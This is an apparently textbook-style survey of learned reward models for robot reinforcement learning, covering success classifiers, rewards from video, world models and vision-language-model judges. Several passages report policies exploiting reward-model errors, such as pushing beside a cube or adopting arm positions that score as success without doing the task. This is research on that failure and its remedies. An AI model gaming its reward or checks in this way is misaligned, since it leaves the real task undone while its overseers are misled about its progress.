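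### Asking a person about the most convincing images

Singh and colleagues reduced the number of images needed with a method called RAQ (reinforcement learning with active goal queries). The robot occasionally shows a person one image from its recent experience, the person says whether it shows success, and the classifier trains on the answer as a new label.

RAQ shows a person the image with the highest predicted probability of success. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than the textbook active learning rule, which picks an image with a probability near 0.5 because its label should improve the classifier most. In the pushing example, the classifier gave the peculiar arm movement a probability of 1.0, so the textbook rule would have missed the most harmful mistake in the run. The images with the highest scores are also the ones the policy is learning to reproduce. If the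 person says no, the label removes a false success that the policy was about to exploit, and if the person says yes, it adds a real success from the robot's own experience, perhaps from an angle that the first photographs lacked.

The combined method, VICE-RAQ, takes failures from the policy's experience, as VICE does, and adds successes from the person's answers. Automatic labelling provides plenty of failures without human work, whereas RAQ alone would have to ask about every false success to find it. Automatic labelling also mislabels real successes as failures, and the person's answers correct some of those labels.

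A classifier with only about 80 success images can easily learn to separate them perfectly from everything else. Its output then jumps from near 0 to near 1, and the policy gets no indication that it is getting closer. Singh and colleagues countered this with mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels:

blended image = λ · image₁ + (1 − λ) · image₂

blended label = λ · label₁ + (1 − λ) · label₂

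For each pair of images, mixup draws a random weight λ between 0 and 1 and blends the images and their labels in that proportion. A blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image has a target of 0.7, so the network has to learn a gradual transition, which makes the score smoother. But the blends look like double exposures, unlike anything the camera will see, so mixup can't guarantee that the score rises as the arm approaches the goal.

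### Pushing, draping and shelving with a real arm

Singh and colleagues tested VICE-RAQ on a real robot arm with 84-by-84 camera images. The arm had to push a mug onto a white coaster, drape a cloth over a box without crumpling it, and insert a book from a random starting position into any empty slot in a bookshelf. Each task began with about 80 success images. They trained with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience and so needs less time on the robot.

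They ran ten test trials per task. Both methods were given the same goal but very different reward models:

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE-RAQ | Questions to the person | Robot time for VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0% | 100% | 25 | just over 1 hour |
| Draping | 0% | 100% | at most 75 | under 4 hours |
| Bookshelf | 0% | 100% | at most 75 | under 4 hours |

A policy that succeeds 75% of the time would still get ten out of ten in about 6% of such tests, so the table doesn't show that VICE-RAQ policies never fail. But the gap between 0% and 100% on all three tasks is too large to be chance. It is unclear how much of the gap depends on the particular failures in the fixed classifier's training set.

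The bookshelf task shows an advantage of success classifiers over a single target image. The shelf had several empty slots, so success looked different depending on which one the book filled. The policy usually chose the slot nearest to where the book started. A reward based on similarity to one target image would have trained the policy to put the book in the slot shown in that image, however far away it was.

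For draping, Singh and colleagues also trained a policy with a hand-written reward based on the straight-line distance between the gripper and a goal position. This policy moved the gripper directly to the goal and failed, because no straight path lays the cloth over the box. The experiment shows that a policy can maximise a position reward and still fail at the task. It is weaker evidence for the value of the learned reward, because this policy also had no camera and saw only the gripper's position. The experiment would have isolated the effect of the reward if both policies had seen the same images. Somebody could also have written a better reward by hand, such as one that first led the gripper up and over the box.

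Singh, Levine and others later used VICE to provide the reward in R3L, a robot learning system described in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The reward still came from success images, but learning control directly from images remained hard, so they also trained an encoder, with its own objective and no labels, to compress the camera images.

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, removed the reward model. Their method learns a value function directly from success examples and the robot's experience, so it estimates the chance of future success without first scoring each image. This requires training one fewer network, but people no longer have a separate reward to inspect.

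### A fixed classifier returns

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) packaged these ideas as free software for training real robots. Users can choose a fixed classifier, VICE or a hand-written reward. For inserting a circuit board, the reward was based on the gripper's position, because the gripper held the board rigidly and the board's position could be calculated from its own. The software trained policies for circuit board insertion, cable routing and moving objects between bins in 25 to 50 minutes on average.

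Its successor, HIL-SERL, dropped VICE and the queries. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) went back to a classifier trained once for each task, the design that had scored 0% in 2019, and added a person who takes control when the robot goes wrong. The study later appeared in *Science Robotics*, according to Tech Briefs.

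Work on a new task begins with the classifier. An operator steers the robot through the task with a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves in all directions, and presses its button when the task is complete. This takes about five minutes and yields roughly 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. The classifier is an image network already trained on photographs, with two small layers on top. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. Whenever it gets stuck or is about to fail, the operator briefly takes over, and the program stores the correction with the demonstrations. Half of every training batch comes from this store and half from the robot's own experience. Interventions are frequent at first and taper off as the policy improves.

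The reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements. Discounting also favors faster success. The trained policy inserted a memory card in 4.8 seconds, compared with 8.3 seconds for a policy that imitated the operator. The robot acts ten times a second with γ = 0.97, so at the start of the episode, a success after 48 steps has a discounted value of 0.23, and one after 83 steps has a value of 0.08.

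Luo and colleagues tested each policy in 100 trials, and all the policies succeeded every time. The table compares these results with imitation learning. For most tasks, imitation learning used as many episodes and corrections as HIL-SERL. For Jenga and pan flipping, where corrections are impractical, it used 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

| Task | Classifier accuracy | Training time (hours) | Success of imitation |
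|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 97% | 1.5 | 29% |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 95% | 1 | 79% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 96% | 2.5 | 26% |
| Press a cable into a clip | 97% | 1.25 | 95% |
| Shelf, first side panel | 97% | 2 | 77% |
| Shelf, second side panel | 97% | 1.75 | 79% |
| Shelf, top panel | 95% | 1 | 35% |
| Fit a car dashboard part | 98% | 2 | 41% |
| Hand an object between two arms | 99% | 2.5 | 79% |
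| Fit a timing belt | 96% | 6 | 2% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | no classifier | 1.25 | 8% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 97% | 1 | 46% |

The timing belt task took much longer than the other tasks, which took 1 to 2.5 hours each. For Jenga, a person judged the outcome of each episode once. With 20 steps per episode and 10,000 steps in total, this required about 500 judgments, far more than the 75 questions in VICE-RAQ.

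Evidence from outside the reward model also supports some results. After the robot completed all four motherboard tasks in a row, the computer started, which would not have happened if the policy had learned to satisfy its classifiers without doing the tasks.

### Why the policies did not fool it

A classifier with 97% accuracy could still reward many failed episodes. If it wrongly accepted a random 3% of failure images, a failed episode of 100 steps would have a 95% chance of earning a reward at some point. The policies' success suggests that errors were far rarer during training, or occurred in situations the robots seldom reached. Accuracy on recorded images does not show which explanation is correct.

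Luo and colleagues' direct defence against the classifier's mistakes is to collect more images of them. If the classifier reports success while the robot is holding the memory card in the air, the operator records more images of that situation and labels them as failures. RAQ also relied on a person to find false successes, but its program chose the images. In HIL-SERL the operator sees the mistakes happen and can produce many similar examples in a minute. Extra cameras help with mistakes that more labels can't fix. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object had fooled people because they saw it from a single viewpoint. Luo and colleagues cropped the images to the relevant part and added side cameras where the wrist cameras didn't show enough.

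Other features of the design probably also prevent false positives, although Luo and colleagues chose them mainly to speed up learning. The reward is 0 or 1, so a policy gets no reward for raising the score of a failure from 0.01 to 0.3, and can find an image that the classifier wrongly accepts only by chance. A logarithmic reward would increase with the score, and so could lead the policy to such an image gradually. Demonstrations and corrections make a chance discovery less likely. Plots of the memory-card task show the arm's positions narrowing during training into a funnel around the paths the operator had shown it, where the classifier had the most training images.

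The price is that the robot can hardly learn without the operator. Luo and colleagues removed the human help on three tasks while keeping the same kind of reward:

| Task | No human help | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard part | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flip an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Without demonstrations or corrections, the arm had no first success to learn from. VICE-RAQ had started without demonstrations because its reward varied even among failures, but its tasks were less precise, so the comparison doesn't show which reward is better. Luo and colleagues also didn't vary the classifier. Their results show that a fixed classifier can support reliable training when a person guides the robot, but not how much of the protection comes from the extra failure images, the 0-or-1 reward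 or the corrections.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot. The value function then overestimates how well the policy would do on its own from the situations before the intervention, and training can become unstable.

### One classifier for every task

The tests covered a narrow range of conditions, with starting positions that varied by a few centimetres and no trials in unstructured surroundings such as a home. Each new task requires a new classifier, new demonstrations and a policy trained from scratch. Luo and colleagues are also unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks, and suggest splitting them into shorter ones. They assembled their shelf this way, using three separately trained policies joined by scripted movements. All ten attempts succeeded, with up to two tries allowed for each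 part.

The design is still in use. *ReF-HIL* (2026) adapts HIL-SERL to another robot arm and uses it as a baseline on five tasks. *PAKT* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks, because a peg in its hole looks little like a memory card in its slot. It gives a reward of 1 only when the predicted probability exceeds 0.85. A higher threshold rejects more false successes but also more real ones, and a failure scored 1.0 still earns the reward. Vision-language models can judge success on many tasks without a new classifier for each, and later reward models that score progress have trained policies better than learned yes-or-no judgments have.

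## Rewards learned from video and inside world models, 2016–2026

To train a success classifier, somebody has to sort images into successes and failures. Video of people or robots doing a task well takes less work, because it already shows the finished task and the steps leading to it, and researchers have built rewards from both. Other systems train the policy on video generated by a network that also predicts the rewards. Almost none of these methods need a person to label successes, but somebody still has to choose the goal image or the recordings.

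### Distance to a goal image

Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016), in *Perceptual Reward Functions*, rewarded an agent for making its screen look like a picture of the goal:

reward = 1 / e^D

Edwards and colleagues set the reward to e^(−D), where D is the distance between an image of the current state and an image of the goal, measured with hand-designed features that describe edges and ignore colour. The reward is 1 when the images are identical, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.05 at a distance of 3. For Breakout, the goal image was a black screen made in a paint program, since a finished game has no bricks left. The agent reached a nearly optimal score and beat an agent that received 1 for each brick, although the second agent's learning rate probably needed tuning. Because the reward is positive in every state, an agent can collect it just by staying alive. Edwards and colleagues limited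 the length of episodes and left this problem for later work.

Edge features measure how similar two images look, not how much of the task remains. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained a network called VIP whose distances reflect time instead. It learned from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. The program takes a stretch of video, treats its last frame as the goal and charges 1 for every frame before it. A frame n steps before the goal then has the value

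V = −(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

With a reward of −1 for each step before the goal and γ = 0.98, a frame 10 steps from the goal has a value V of −9.1, and one 100 steps away has a value of −43. VIP converts each image into a list of numbers, φ, and uses the negative distance between a frame's φ and the goal's φ as V. Training adjusts φ until these distances fit the rewards. The training objective contains no actions, so VIP can train on ordinary video.

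The frozen network then rewards a robot for every reduction in distance:

r = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o') − φ(g)‖

Here o and o' are the images before and after an action, and g is the goal image.

This reward can discourage a necessary detour. Suppose an arm has gripped a mug badly and must back away to grip it again. The distance to the goal image is 4. Backing away raises it to 6, and twelve steps later the arm puts the mug in place and the distance drops to 0. The arm loses 2 at once and gains 6 later, whereas holding still earns 0. With γ = 0.99 the detour is worth 3.3, but with γ = 0.9 it is worth −0.3, so the arm earns more by keeping its bad grip. A planner that looks only ten steps ahead includes the loss but not the later gain. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, uses the same case to compare designs. A distance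 in feature space can count the retreat as lost progress, while a score trained on elapsed time can reward it whether or not it helps.

Ma and colleagues tested VIP in a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera views. A planner tried out sequences of actions in the simulator and kept those with the highest reward. With VIP, it solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it tried more sequences. With other image networks, trying more sequences often made the results worse, because the planner found arm positions that scored well without advancing the task.

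Reinforcement learning with VIP's reward succeeded in about 40% of cases. An agent with the same image features but only the simulator's true success signal solved no tasks. This comparison shows the advantage of rewarding every step, not that VIP judges success better than the simulator. On 8 of the 12 tasks, VIP's reward from at least one camera view correlated strongly with a hand-written progress reward.

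Ma and colleagues recorded about 20 demonstrations per task on a real robot and trained policies to imitate them. In some runs they weighted each recorded action by exp(τr), where τ is a constant, to emphasize actions that reduced the distance. R3M is another network used for comparison, trained on the same human video. The table gives success rates over ten attempts.

| Task | VIP features, equal weights | VIP features, VIP reward | R3M features, R3M reward |
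|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% | 80% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Place a melon | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% | 0% |

The weighting would also reduce the influence of the retreat with the mug. With τ = 1, an action that raises the distance by 2 has a weight of 0.14, and one that lowers it by 1 has a weight of 2.7.

A goal image does not show the steps that lead to it or which of its details matter. LIV, a related network from 2023, also aligns images with language, so a sentence can specify the goal in place of a photograph. The reward still measures similarity, however, and Krack and colleagues point out that similarity does not always mean progress.

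### Elapsed time as a measure of progress

The order of frames in a video provides information about the steps in between. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PROGRESSOR*, trained a network on three frames from an expert video: a starting frame i, a later goal frame g and a frame j between them. The label is the share of the time that has passed:

progress = (j − i) / (g − i)

If the clip runs from frame 0 to frame 80, frame 20 has a progress of 0.25. The network outputs an estimate μ and its uncertainty σ, and the policy receives

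r = μ − 0.4H

H is the entropy of the estimate and rises with the logarithm of σ. Dividing σ by four adds 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.55 to the reward, more than completing half the task adds, so a familiar image can receive a higher reward than an unfamiliar one that is further along in the task.

Time labels can count backing away with the mug as progress if the experts in the videos also backed away to regrasp. They also count pauses as progress, and later tests found that many progress scores follow elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Ayalew and colleagues assume that experts always make progress and acknowledge that this may not hold for every task.

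Expert videos also contain no clumsy behaviour, which is most of what an untrained policy produces. PROGRESSOR deals with this much as VICE did, by training the reward model on the policy's own images. The target for these images is 0.9 times the model's current estimate, while expert frames keep their original labels. Each update shrinks mistaken high scores, but it also shrinks the scores of real successes.

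Ayalew and colleagues tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 expert videos for each. They used the simulator's true reward only to measure results. On opening a drawer and hammering a nail, PROGRESSOR outperformed five earlier methods with a tenth of the training budget. The updates helped most on hammering and opening a door. On the simple point-reaching task, performance peaked early and then declined, probably because the updates were penalising a policy that already behaved like the expert.

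PROGRESSOR was also trained on 1.29 million frames of people working in kitchens and used to weight real robot demonstrations, as Ma and colleagues had done with VIP. In half of the 40 demonstrations for each task, the robot failed, for example by missing the drawer handle by a few centimetres. PROGRESSOR led to a higher average success rate over four tasks than VIP, R3M or a prompted vision-language model.

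### The likelihood of the agent's video

A network that predicts the next frame of expert videos can also provide a reward. If the agent behaves like an expert, its next frame should be easy to predict. VIPER, introduced by Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, uses the logarithm of the probability that the frozen network gives to the frame the agent actually produced:

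r = ln p(next frame | earlier frames) + β × exploration bonus

In the control tasks, the program compresses each frame into 64 codes. If the network gives every correct code a probability of 0.9, the first term is 64 × ln 0.9 = −6.7. At a probability of 0.5, it is −44.4.

The bonus is necessary because the most likely video is not a typical one. Escontrela and colleagues compare this to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, but a real sequence has about 400 tails. In the same way, an agent that only maximises likelihood looks for the most predictable frames, which may show a robot doing nothing. To reproduce the whole range of expert behaviour, the agent has to minimise the divergence between its own videos and the experts':

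divergence = −(average log-likelihood of the agent's videos) − (entropy of the agent's videos)

VIPER approximates the entropy term, which favours variety, with a bonus for unfamiliar situations. The bonus also helps the agent escape from mediocre behaviour early in training. When Escontrela and colleagues set the bonus's weight, β, to 0, the policy's behaviour collapsed.

VIPER was tested on 28 tasks and compared with agents trained on the true reward. It performed nearly as well as those agents on 15 simulated control tasks, where they also had access to the exact state, and approached their scores on seven Atari games. It did better than they did on six robot-arm tasks because the true reward there arrived only after a long sequence of correct actions.

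However, the expert videos depended on information that a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. For the control tasks and Atari, the videos came from agents trained on the true reward, and Escontrela and colleagues kept only the best 50 or 100 of 1,000 episodes. A planner with access to the exact state produced the videos for the arm. Nobody labelled individual frames, but the selection of videos already separated good behaviour from bad.

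Likelihood also doesn't distinguish what matters for the task from what merely appears in the videos. The opponent never scored in the Pong videos, so when it scored during training, the unfamiliar number on the screen disturbed the reward, and the agent played erratically until the researchers masked the scoreboard. In the robot-arm videos, consecutive frames were so similar that the network gave a high likelihood to an arm at rest, and the policies rarely moved the arm. Using only every fourth frame fixed this.

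Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, replaced the likelihood of the agent's frame with a measure of how much the network's own predictions vary:

−H = average of ln p(predicted frame | last two frames)

After expert-like frames, a video model trained on experts makes similar predictions each time. After unfamiliar frames, its predictions differ more, and the reward is lower. In most tasks the full reward was

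r = 0.05 × (rescaled −H) + 0.95 × novelty bonus + true success reward

This reward improved performance over the best alternative by 38% on seven tasks with a simulated gripper and by 35% on three with a simulated hand. Every method also received the true success reward, which Huang and colleagues call crucial for complex tasks. The results therefore show that expert video can speed up learning, but not that it can replace the success reward. VIPER did worse than a novelty bonus alone, which Huang and colleagues attribute to large differences in the size of VIPER's rewards between tasks.

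### A small network trained on simulator rewards

Expert videos tie the reward to one expert's route. In one simulated closing task, the expert arm first moves away from the object it has to close. Krack and colleagues point out that a model trained on this recording would reward the detour. Their own network, Rewarding DINO, learns from the simulator's hand-written rewards instead. The program picks two states from the same task and trains the network to give a higher score to the one with the higher true reward:

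loss = ln(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)/2))

Here s₁ is the score of the better state and s₂ is the score of the worse one. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss from the Atari work, with the simulator in place of the human rater.

The training data came from 770 episodes of 24 tasks. The episodes mixed expert and random movements so that the network would also learn to score states no expert visits. The network is small and processes only the current images, so scoring every step of training takes little compute. Diffusion Reward, by comparison, refines a predicted frame ten times for each reward.

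On new episodes, Rewarding DINO ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by 6% to 70% of the full range. It did worse on larger differences, partly because an object that has just slipped from the gripper looks almost the same as one still in its grasp. Krack and colleagues then trained policies on eight of the tasks, using the true success signal and potential-based shaping from the network's score. Policies solved most tasks only with this shaping or the simulator's full reward, and none solved the assembly task with any reward.

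The network lacks information about tasks for which nobody has written a reward. When it was trained on opening a drawer but not on closing one, its accuracy was 93% on opening and 51% on closing, about chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the true reward for closing is mostly 0 or 1 and gives no partial credit. On expert episodes alone, the rank correlation with the true reward fell less, from 0.94 to 0.72.

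### Predicted rewards in imagined Minecraft

A policy that learns from these rewards by trial and error has to act in a real environment or a simulator. A world model removes that requirement by predicting what the agent would observe after each action, so the policy can train on imagined steps instead. In Dreamer, a series of agents developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, a small output network called the reward head predicts the reward for each imagined step.

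*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version of Dreamer, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data. It learned while playing the game. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. The recordings included the players' mouse and keyboard actions and a log of game events.

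The log provides the reward labels. When it records that a player mined a piece of wood, the reward for that task is 1, and otherwise it is 0. At each moment t, the reward head predicts the current reward and the next eight:

loss = −[ln p(rₜ | hₜ) + … + ln p(rₜ₊₈ | hₜ)]

Here hₜ is the network's summary of the recent video and the current task. If the head assigns a probability of 0.2 to the logged reward, that term of the loss is 1.6, and at 0.9 it is 0.1.

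A reward model trained on human comparisons infers an unspecified reward from raters' choices, and it can learn their mistakes along with their preferences. Dreamer's reward head learns to predict a reward that somebody has already defined and recorded, so it avoids raters' mistakes but can't be trained without that record. Its predictions can still be wrong, especially in imagined situations unlike any in the recordings.

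After this training, Hafner and colleagues froze the world model and the reward head. The policy had already learned to imitate the players. It now started from recorded moments, acted in the imagined future and received only predicted rewards, while a penalty kept it close to its original imitation. To prevent overly optimistic futures, the team trained the video predictions on randomly chosen recordings, without the extra successful clips used for the policy.

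They then tested the policy in the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes, giving it a fixed list of sub-tasks to follow. The table shows how often it obtained each item.

| Item | Imitation only | After imagined practice |
|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ore | 62.9% | 66.7% |
| Iron ingot | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Practice inside the world model helped most with the harder items. In episodes that produced an iron pickaxe, it also cut the average time to get one from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, though it did so in only about seven of the 1,000 episodes. Hafner and colleagues did not train the same policy in the real game with the true reward, so the results don't show how much the predicted rewards reduced its performance.

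The world model has no information about events more than 9.6 seconds ago, and items in its imagined inventory sometimes change or become unclear. Both limitations matter because the task takes experienced players about 20 minutes and depends on which materials they have collected.

### Scoring imagined robot video

Robots have no event log, so somebody has to label the outcomes of recorded attempts. In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) labelled outcomes for a video model that predicts what a robot's camera will show after a series of movements. They then used its predictions to train a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

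Existing video models often turned near misses into successes. When the gripper closed just beside an object, the imagined video could still show the object in its grasp. Liu and colleagues therefore collected successful attempts and failures that came close, about 50 of each for every new task. They added a reward head to the video model and trained both together:

loss = video prediction loss + λ × sum of (predicted reward − labelled reward)²

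The labelled reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. During policy training, a predicted reward above a threshold counts as success.

The model was tested by giving it recorded movements and comparing the imagined outcome with the real one. The table shows how often the imagined video ended in the correct outcome.

| Training | Simulated task 1 | Simulated task 2 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
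| Full method | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| No near misses | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| No reward head | 68% | 70% | 80% |

Learning to predict the reward therefore also made the video more accurate. The reward head matched the real outcome in 88%, 90% and 94% of these cases, compared with 84%, 58% and 84% for a general vision-language model that judged the same imagined videos. Across all eight test tasks, the reward head was right 87% of the time, so about one imagined attempt in eight would receive the wrong reward.

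Even so, training in imagination raised the average success rate on six simulated tasks from 83% to 96%. Policies trained in the actual simulator with true rewards reached about 99%, averaged over the larger groups of tasks from which the six came. The remaining gap was larger on the real robot, with 30 attempts per task:

| Task | Imitation only | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
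| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Neighbouring columns differ by only four to seven successes, so some of the improvements may be due to chance. The gain over both rounds is more convincing.

The reward head works from the same internal representation that produces the video, so if the model wrongly predicts that the cube moves, the head is likely to reward the false success. A separate judge would be given the same false video and would also have no information about what the real cube would have done. In the first round, the policy exploited this error by moving the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. Liu and colleagues ran the policy on the real robot, added those attempts to the training data and retrained the video model. In the second round, the policy pushed the cube more precisely.

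Two other systems from 2026, WoVR and VLAW, also alternate between improving the world model and improving the policy, but they use a separate reward model to score the video. World-VLA-Loop still cannot handle longer tasks, because its generated video becomes too blurred after about 300 frames for the reward to be reliable.

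## General vision-language models as judges, 2022–2026

The reward models described so far were trained on material about their tasks, such as human comparisons, success photographs, expert video or a simulator's rewards. A general vision-language model (VLM) is trained on a wide range of images and text, so it may recognise an open drawer without such material. The designer then only has to describe the task in a sentence. Researchers have turned VLMs into reward models by measuring how well an image matches the sentence, or by asking the VLM whether the task is done, which of two images is better, or how much of the task is complete.

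### Matching behaviour to instructions before large models

Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2020), in *PixL2R*, trained a network from scratch to relate language to behaviour. They recorded a simulated robot arm in 1,300 scenes covering 13 tasks, and online workers wrote 520 descriptions such as "Push the green button". The network took video from three cameras and one description, and output a score between −1 and 1. Its training target was

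target = ± (length of the clip so far / length of the full video)

The target's sign is positive if the description matches the video and negative if it doesn't. Halfway through a video of the arm pressing the button, the target is 0.5 for the right description and −0.5 for one about a tap. When a scene contains several objects, the wrong description names another of them, so the network can't succeed just by checking whether the named object is visible.

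The score then served as the potential in the shaping formula. On 16 test scenes, adding the shaping reward to the benchmark's hand-written reward raised the average number of successful episodes per training run from 79 to 127. Goyal and colleagues chose these scenes from a set of 39 because detailed rewards clearly helped in them, so the average gain over all 39 may be smaller. The network works only for objects and words close to those in its training data.

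### Similarity between an image and a sentence

CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, removed much of this restriction. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the caption fits the image. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used the cosine of the angle between them as the reward:

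reward = (t · v) / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

Here t is the encoded task description and v is the encoded image. The reward is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A 2022 project had already rewarded robots this way, but first had to train the image encoder further on a purpose-built robot dataset. Rocamonde and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and called their method VLM-RM.

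An encoded image also reflects the floor, the lighting and the camera angle, none of which matters to the task. VLM-RM can reduce their influence with a second sentence, the baseline, which describes the ordinary situation. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot". The line between the two encoded sentences should then represent the change from not kneeling to kneeling. Let g, b and s be the encoded goal, baseline and image, each scaled to length 1, and let p be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The corrected reward is

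reward = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

With α = 0 this is the cosine again. Because the step from s to p is at right angles to the line, the formula can be split into two parts:

reward = 1 − ½ [‖p − g‖² + (1 − α)² ‖s − p‖²]

The first part measures the remaining distance to the goal along the line, and the second measures everything else in the image. Setting α to 0.5 cuts the second part's weight to a quarter, and setting α to 1 removes that part entirely. Because the line may miss something that matters, Rocamonde and colleagues treat α as a setting to tune.

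The main experiment used no correction. A simulated humanoid had to learn eight poses, each from a one-sentence description. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.

| Pose | Success |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
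| Standing on one leg | 0% |

The humanoid has round feet, so standing on one leg may be physically impossible. CLIP probably could not distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from ordinary standing, because the poses look so similar. The baseline correction didn't help with any of these three poses. The figures are for the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, not a typical run.

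The results depended heavily on the images. With the simulator's original graphics, kneeling succeeded in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. The size of CLIP mattered even more. With the largest of four versions, the humanoid learned to kneel in every episode, while the other three produced no successes. The reward's agreement with human labels had improved gradually with size, so this jump would have been hard to predict from it.

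A single image can't show whether a robot pushed a button or merely stopped beside it. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore encodes the video of a whole episode with a network trained on how-to videos of people. The reward, given once at the end of the episode, is the dot product of this encoding and the encoding of a sentence describing the task or a video demonstrating it. On three simulated tasks, each described by a sentence, agents trained this way earned more than twice the true reward of agents trained with two imitation methods, even though those methods received a demonstration with exact simulator states.

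However, similarity is a weak reward signal for fine manipulation. *Preference VLM* (2025) plots the cosine-similarity reward over an expert's attempt, finds that it only partly tracks the expert's progress, and proposes adding human feedback.

### Asking whether the task is done

A VLM that generates text can answer a question about a video directly. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) asked Flamingo, a DeepMind model, questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" Without further training, its answers were close to random. On first-person videos of everyday activities, it was right 50% of the time, or 52% with four worked examples. Du and colleagues therefore trained it further on human success labels, including labels for about 100,000 robot demonstrations.

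General pretraining still helped when conditions changed. The table compares the trained Flamingo with classifiers built for each setting. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Purpose-built classifier | Flamingo after training |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a medium gear, usual camera | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Insert a medium gear, different camera | 53.1% | 89.8% |
| Simulated household, familiar tasks | 80.6% | 83.4% |
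| Simulated household, new tasks | 49.9% | 59.3% |

Human raters would score about 88% in the household setting because they disagree with one another. An accuracy of 59.3% on new tasks is far too low for the judge to serve as a reward. Du and colleagues used the verdicts only to choose robot demonstrations for a policy to imitate. They never trained the policy against the judge, so it could not learn behaviour that the judge wrongly accepts.

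### Comparisons that train a smaller network

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human raters in Christiano and colleagues' method with a VLM, as Müller and Kudenko later did. The VLM first describes two images from the agent's experience and compares them with the goal. A second query turns that answer into a label of 0 or 1 for the better image, or −1 if there is no clear difference. The program discards the −1 pairs and trains a small image network on the rest with the Bradley–Terry loss. This network supplies the reward at every step.

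Wang and colleagues tested the method on seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding a cloth and carrying a glass of water. They used Gemini Pro as the VLM for every task except cloth folding, where GPT-4V did much better. The results matched or exceeded those from error-free comparisons on six of the seven tasks. They were better for sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the benchmark's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

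On every task, asking the same VLM to score images from 0 to 1 worked worse than asking it to compare them. On the drawer task, most scores were probably 0, so the network trained on them learned to output 0 everywhere. A comparison can still rank two failures that would both score 0. The VLM made more mistakes when the images were similar, but its labels were more often right than wrong on every task. CLIP similarity solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole, and RoboCLIP's sentence-only version did poorly on all three tasks Wang and colleagues tried it on.

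The conditions were favourable. The policies received object positions from the simulator, and only the reward model used images. On the three tasks with a robot arm, Wang and colleagues made the arm transparent in the images given to the VLM, started the gripper near the object and aimed the camera at it. A transparent arm can't hide the object, which prevents the kind of mistake that once led human raters to misjudge a simulated hand.

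*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) replaces the single images with the first, middle and last frames of each clip. This keeps the number of queries low while still showing some movement.

### Estimating how much is complete

A frozen VLM can also provide a progress score, but a straightforward prompt doesn't work. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a completion percentage for each frame of a video shown in its normal order. The percentages usually rose steadily, even when the robot failed, because the order of the frames was enough to produce a plausible answer.

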